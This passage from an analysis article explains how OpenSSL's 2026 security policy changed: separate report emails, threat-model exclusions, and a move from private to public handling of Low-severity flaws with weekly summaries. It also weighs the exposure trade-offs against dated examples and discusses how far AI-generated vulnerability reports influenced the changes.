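The first change is that OpenSSL asks reporters to send a separate e-mail for each issue. This means more messages, but the maintainers can assign, reject or match each one separately. For example, OpenSSL credits a different person or group with fixing each of the seven flaws that Gaynor reported. If several issues arrive in one e-mail, a question about one can easily get lost.

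A clearer threat model gives the maintainers a written reason to reject some reports. Among other things, the June version excludes problems that arise when a program passes an attacker's data to an OpenSSL function that isn't meant to handle it. Earlier CVEs for such problems don't count as precedents. This should shorten some arguments, since a reporter, or an AI system trained on old advisories, could otherwise cite them. Users lose a little information, because OpenSSL may fix an excluded problem without issuing a CVE.

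OpenSSL also added advice to the policy on when to update, recommending that users install fixes for High and Critical flaws as soon as possible and schedule the rest "without undue haste". This matters more when there are five security releases in eight months. Linuxiac still urged users to install the December release as soon as possible because of the number of fixes, although none of the flaws was rated above Moderate.

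The most important change for the workload concerned Low flaws. OpenSSL wrote in the June version that it would generally handle them "in the similar way as the Moderate issues", keeping them private until a release that could combine several fixes. It might make an exception and fix a Low flaw in public if, for example, the danger was rather theoretical and the repair needed a lot of design work.

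Before June, OpenSSL had been less consistent. It had published a Low flaw ahead of its release in March, and three of the ten Low fixes in January had gone through public pull requests. The new default gave attackers less to read, but the maintainers had to develop and review more fixes in private, where fewer people could help, and keep more secrets at once. Low flaws made up 49 of the 64 fixed from April to December.

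Users could wait months for a fix under such a system. Amazon Web Services reported a Low-severity flaw on 18 May that let an attacker make a server hold far more memory than the amount of data the attacker had sent. OpenSSL released the fix on 25 August, 99 days later.

### Low flaws in public from October

By the end of October, OpenSSL had reversed the June default. Under the current text, Low issues "will be developed and fixed in public." OpenSSL now puts the CVE number in the commit message and adds the flaw to its vulnerabilities page. It e-mails a weekly summary of Low fixes and includes them in the next scheduled release. High and Critical flaws still trigger their own release.

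| | June version | Version in force by the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes for Low flaws | Private, with exceptions | Public |
| When users learn of a Low flaw | Normally at the release | In a weekly summary |
| When the fixed version appears | In a release that combines several fixes | In the next scheduled release |
| Moderate flaws | Private until the release | Private until the scheduled release |

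For the maintainers, this removes most of the work of keeping secrets. They can use the normal review process, and anyone can comment on a fix. They should also get fewer duplicate reports, because a researcher who scans the latest code won't find a flaw that OpenSSL has already fixed there. With scheduled release dates, the team doesn't have to choose a new date for each batch.

The drawback for users is that attackers can read about a flaw before the fixed version is out. In the first full cycle, OpenSSL published five Low-severity flaws on 10 November, three on 17 November and four on 24 November, then released the fixed versions on 1 December. Users who wait for a release were exposed for one to three weeks after publication, and slightly longer if an attacker was watching the repository. Those who build OpenSSL themselves could apply the fixes at once.

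The danger depends on whether the Low ratings are right. CVE-2026-124709, from 17 November, affected OpenSSL's QUIC server in its default configuration. A client could keep opening and resetting streams, and the server would leak about 300 bytes of memory for each one. OpenSSL rated the flaw Low because the memory fills slowly. An attacker would need more than three million streams on a connection that stayed open to use up one gigabyte. But SIOS listed it as "Important" in a headline that month, using a term from Red Hat's scale rather than OpenSSL's. An operator who agreed with that rating would have been unhappy to see a full description published two weeks before the release.

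If OpenSSL later decides that a public flaw is Moderate or worse, it promises a new release as soon as possible. It also keeps the first assessment private, since reporters still send everything by e-mail. This is more cautious than curl's rule from the same month, under which reporters post minor flaws publicly themselves.

Users aren't obviously worse off overall. Under the June rule, the flaw that Amazon reported stayed secret but unfixed for 99 days. More than a third of the flaws in the April, June and August advisories had at least two reporters. If others are likely to find a minor flaw anyway, leaving it public for a few weeks may well be safer than keeping it secret for three months.

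### OpenSSL's own account of AI-generated reports

AISLE's customer story says that reports "flooded" the OpenSSL Foundation. OpenSSL's own statements are more restrained. Its AI policy announcement mentions an increase in AI-assisted pull requests and many real vulnerabilities found by AI models, but no flood of false reports. Neither version of its security policy mentions AI.

According to the programme, Mráz (2026) had 40 minutes at the OpenSSL Conference on 14 October to cover the history and current state of the security response process, "including the impact of AI-generated security reports". So OpenSSL considered the effect large enough to include in a general talk about the process. The abstract doesn't say whether that effect was more good reports, more bad ones or both.

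OpenSSL hasn't said that AI-generated reports caused the changes to its security policy. The timing fits that explanation, and several of the new rules would help a team that receives too many reports, but they would help whether people or AI wrote the reports. The only rule change that OpenSSL has publicly linked to AI is the one for contributed code.
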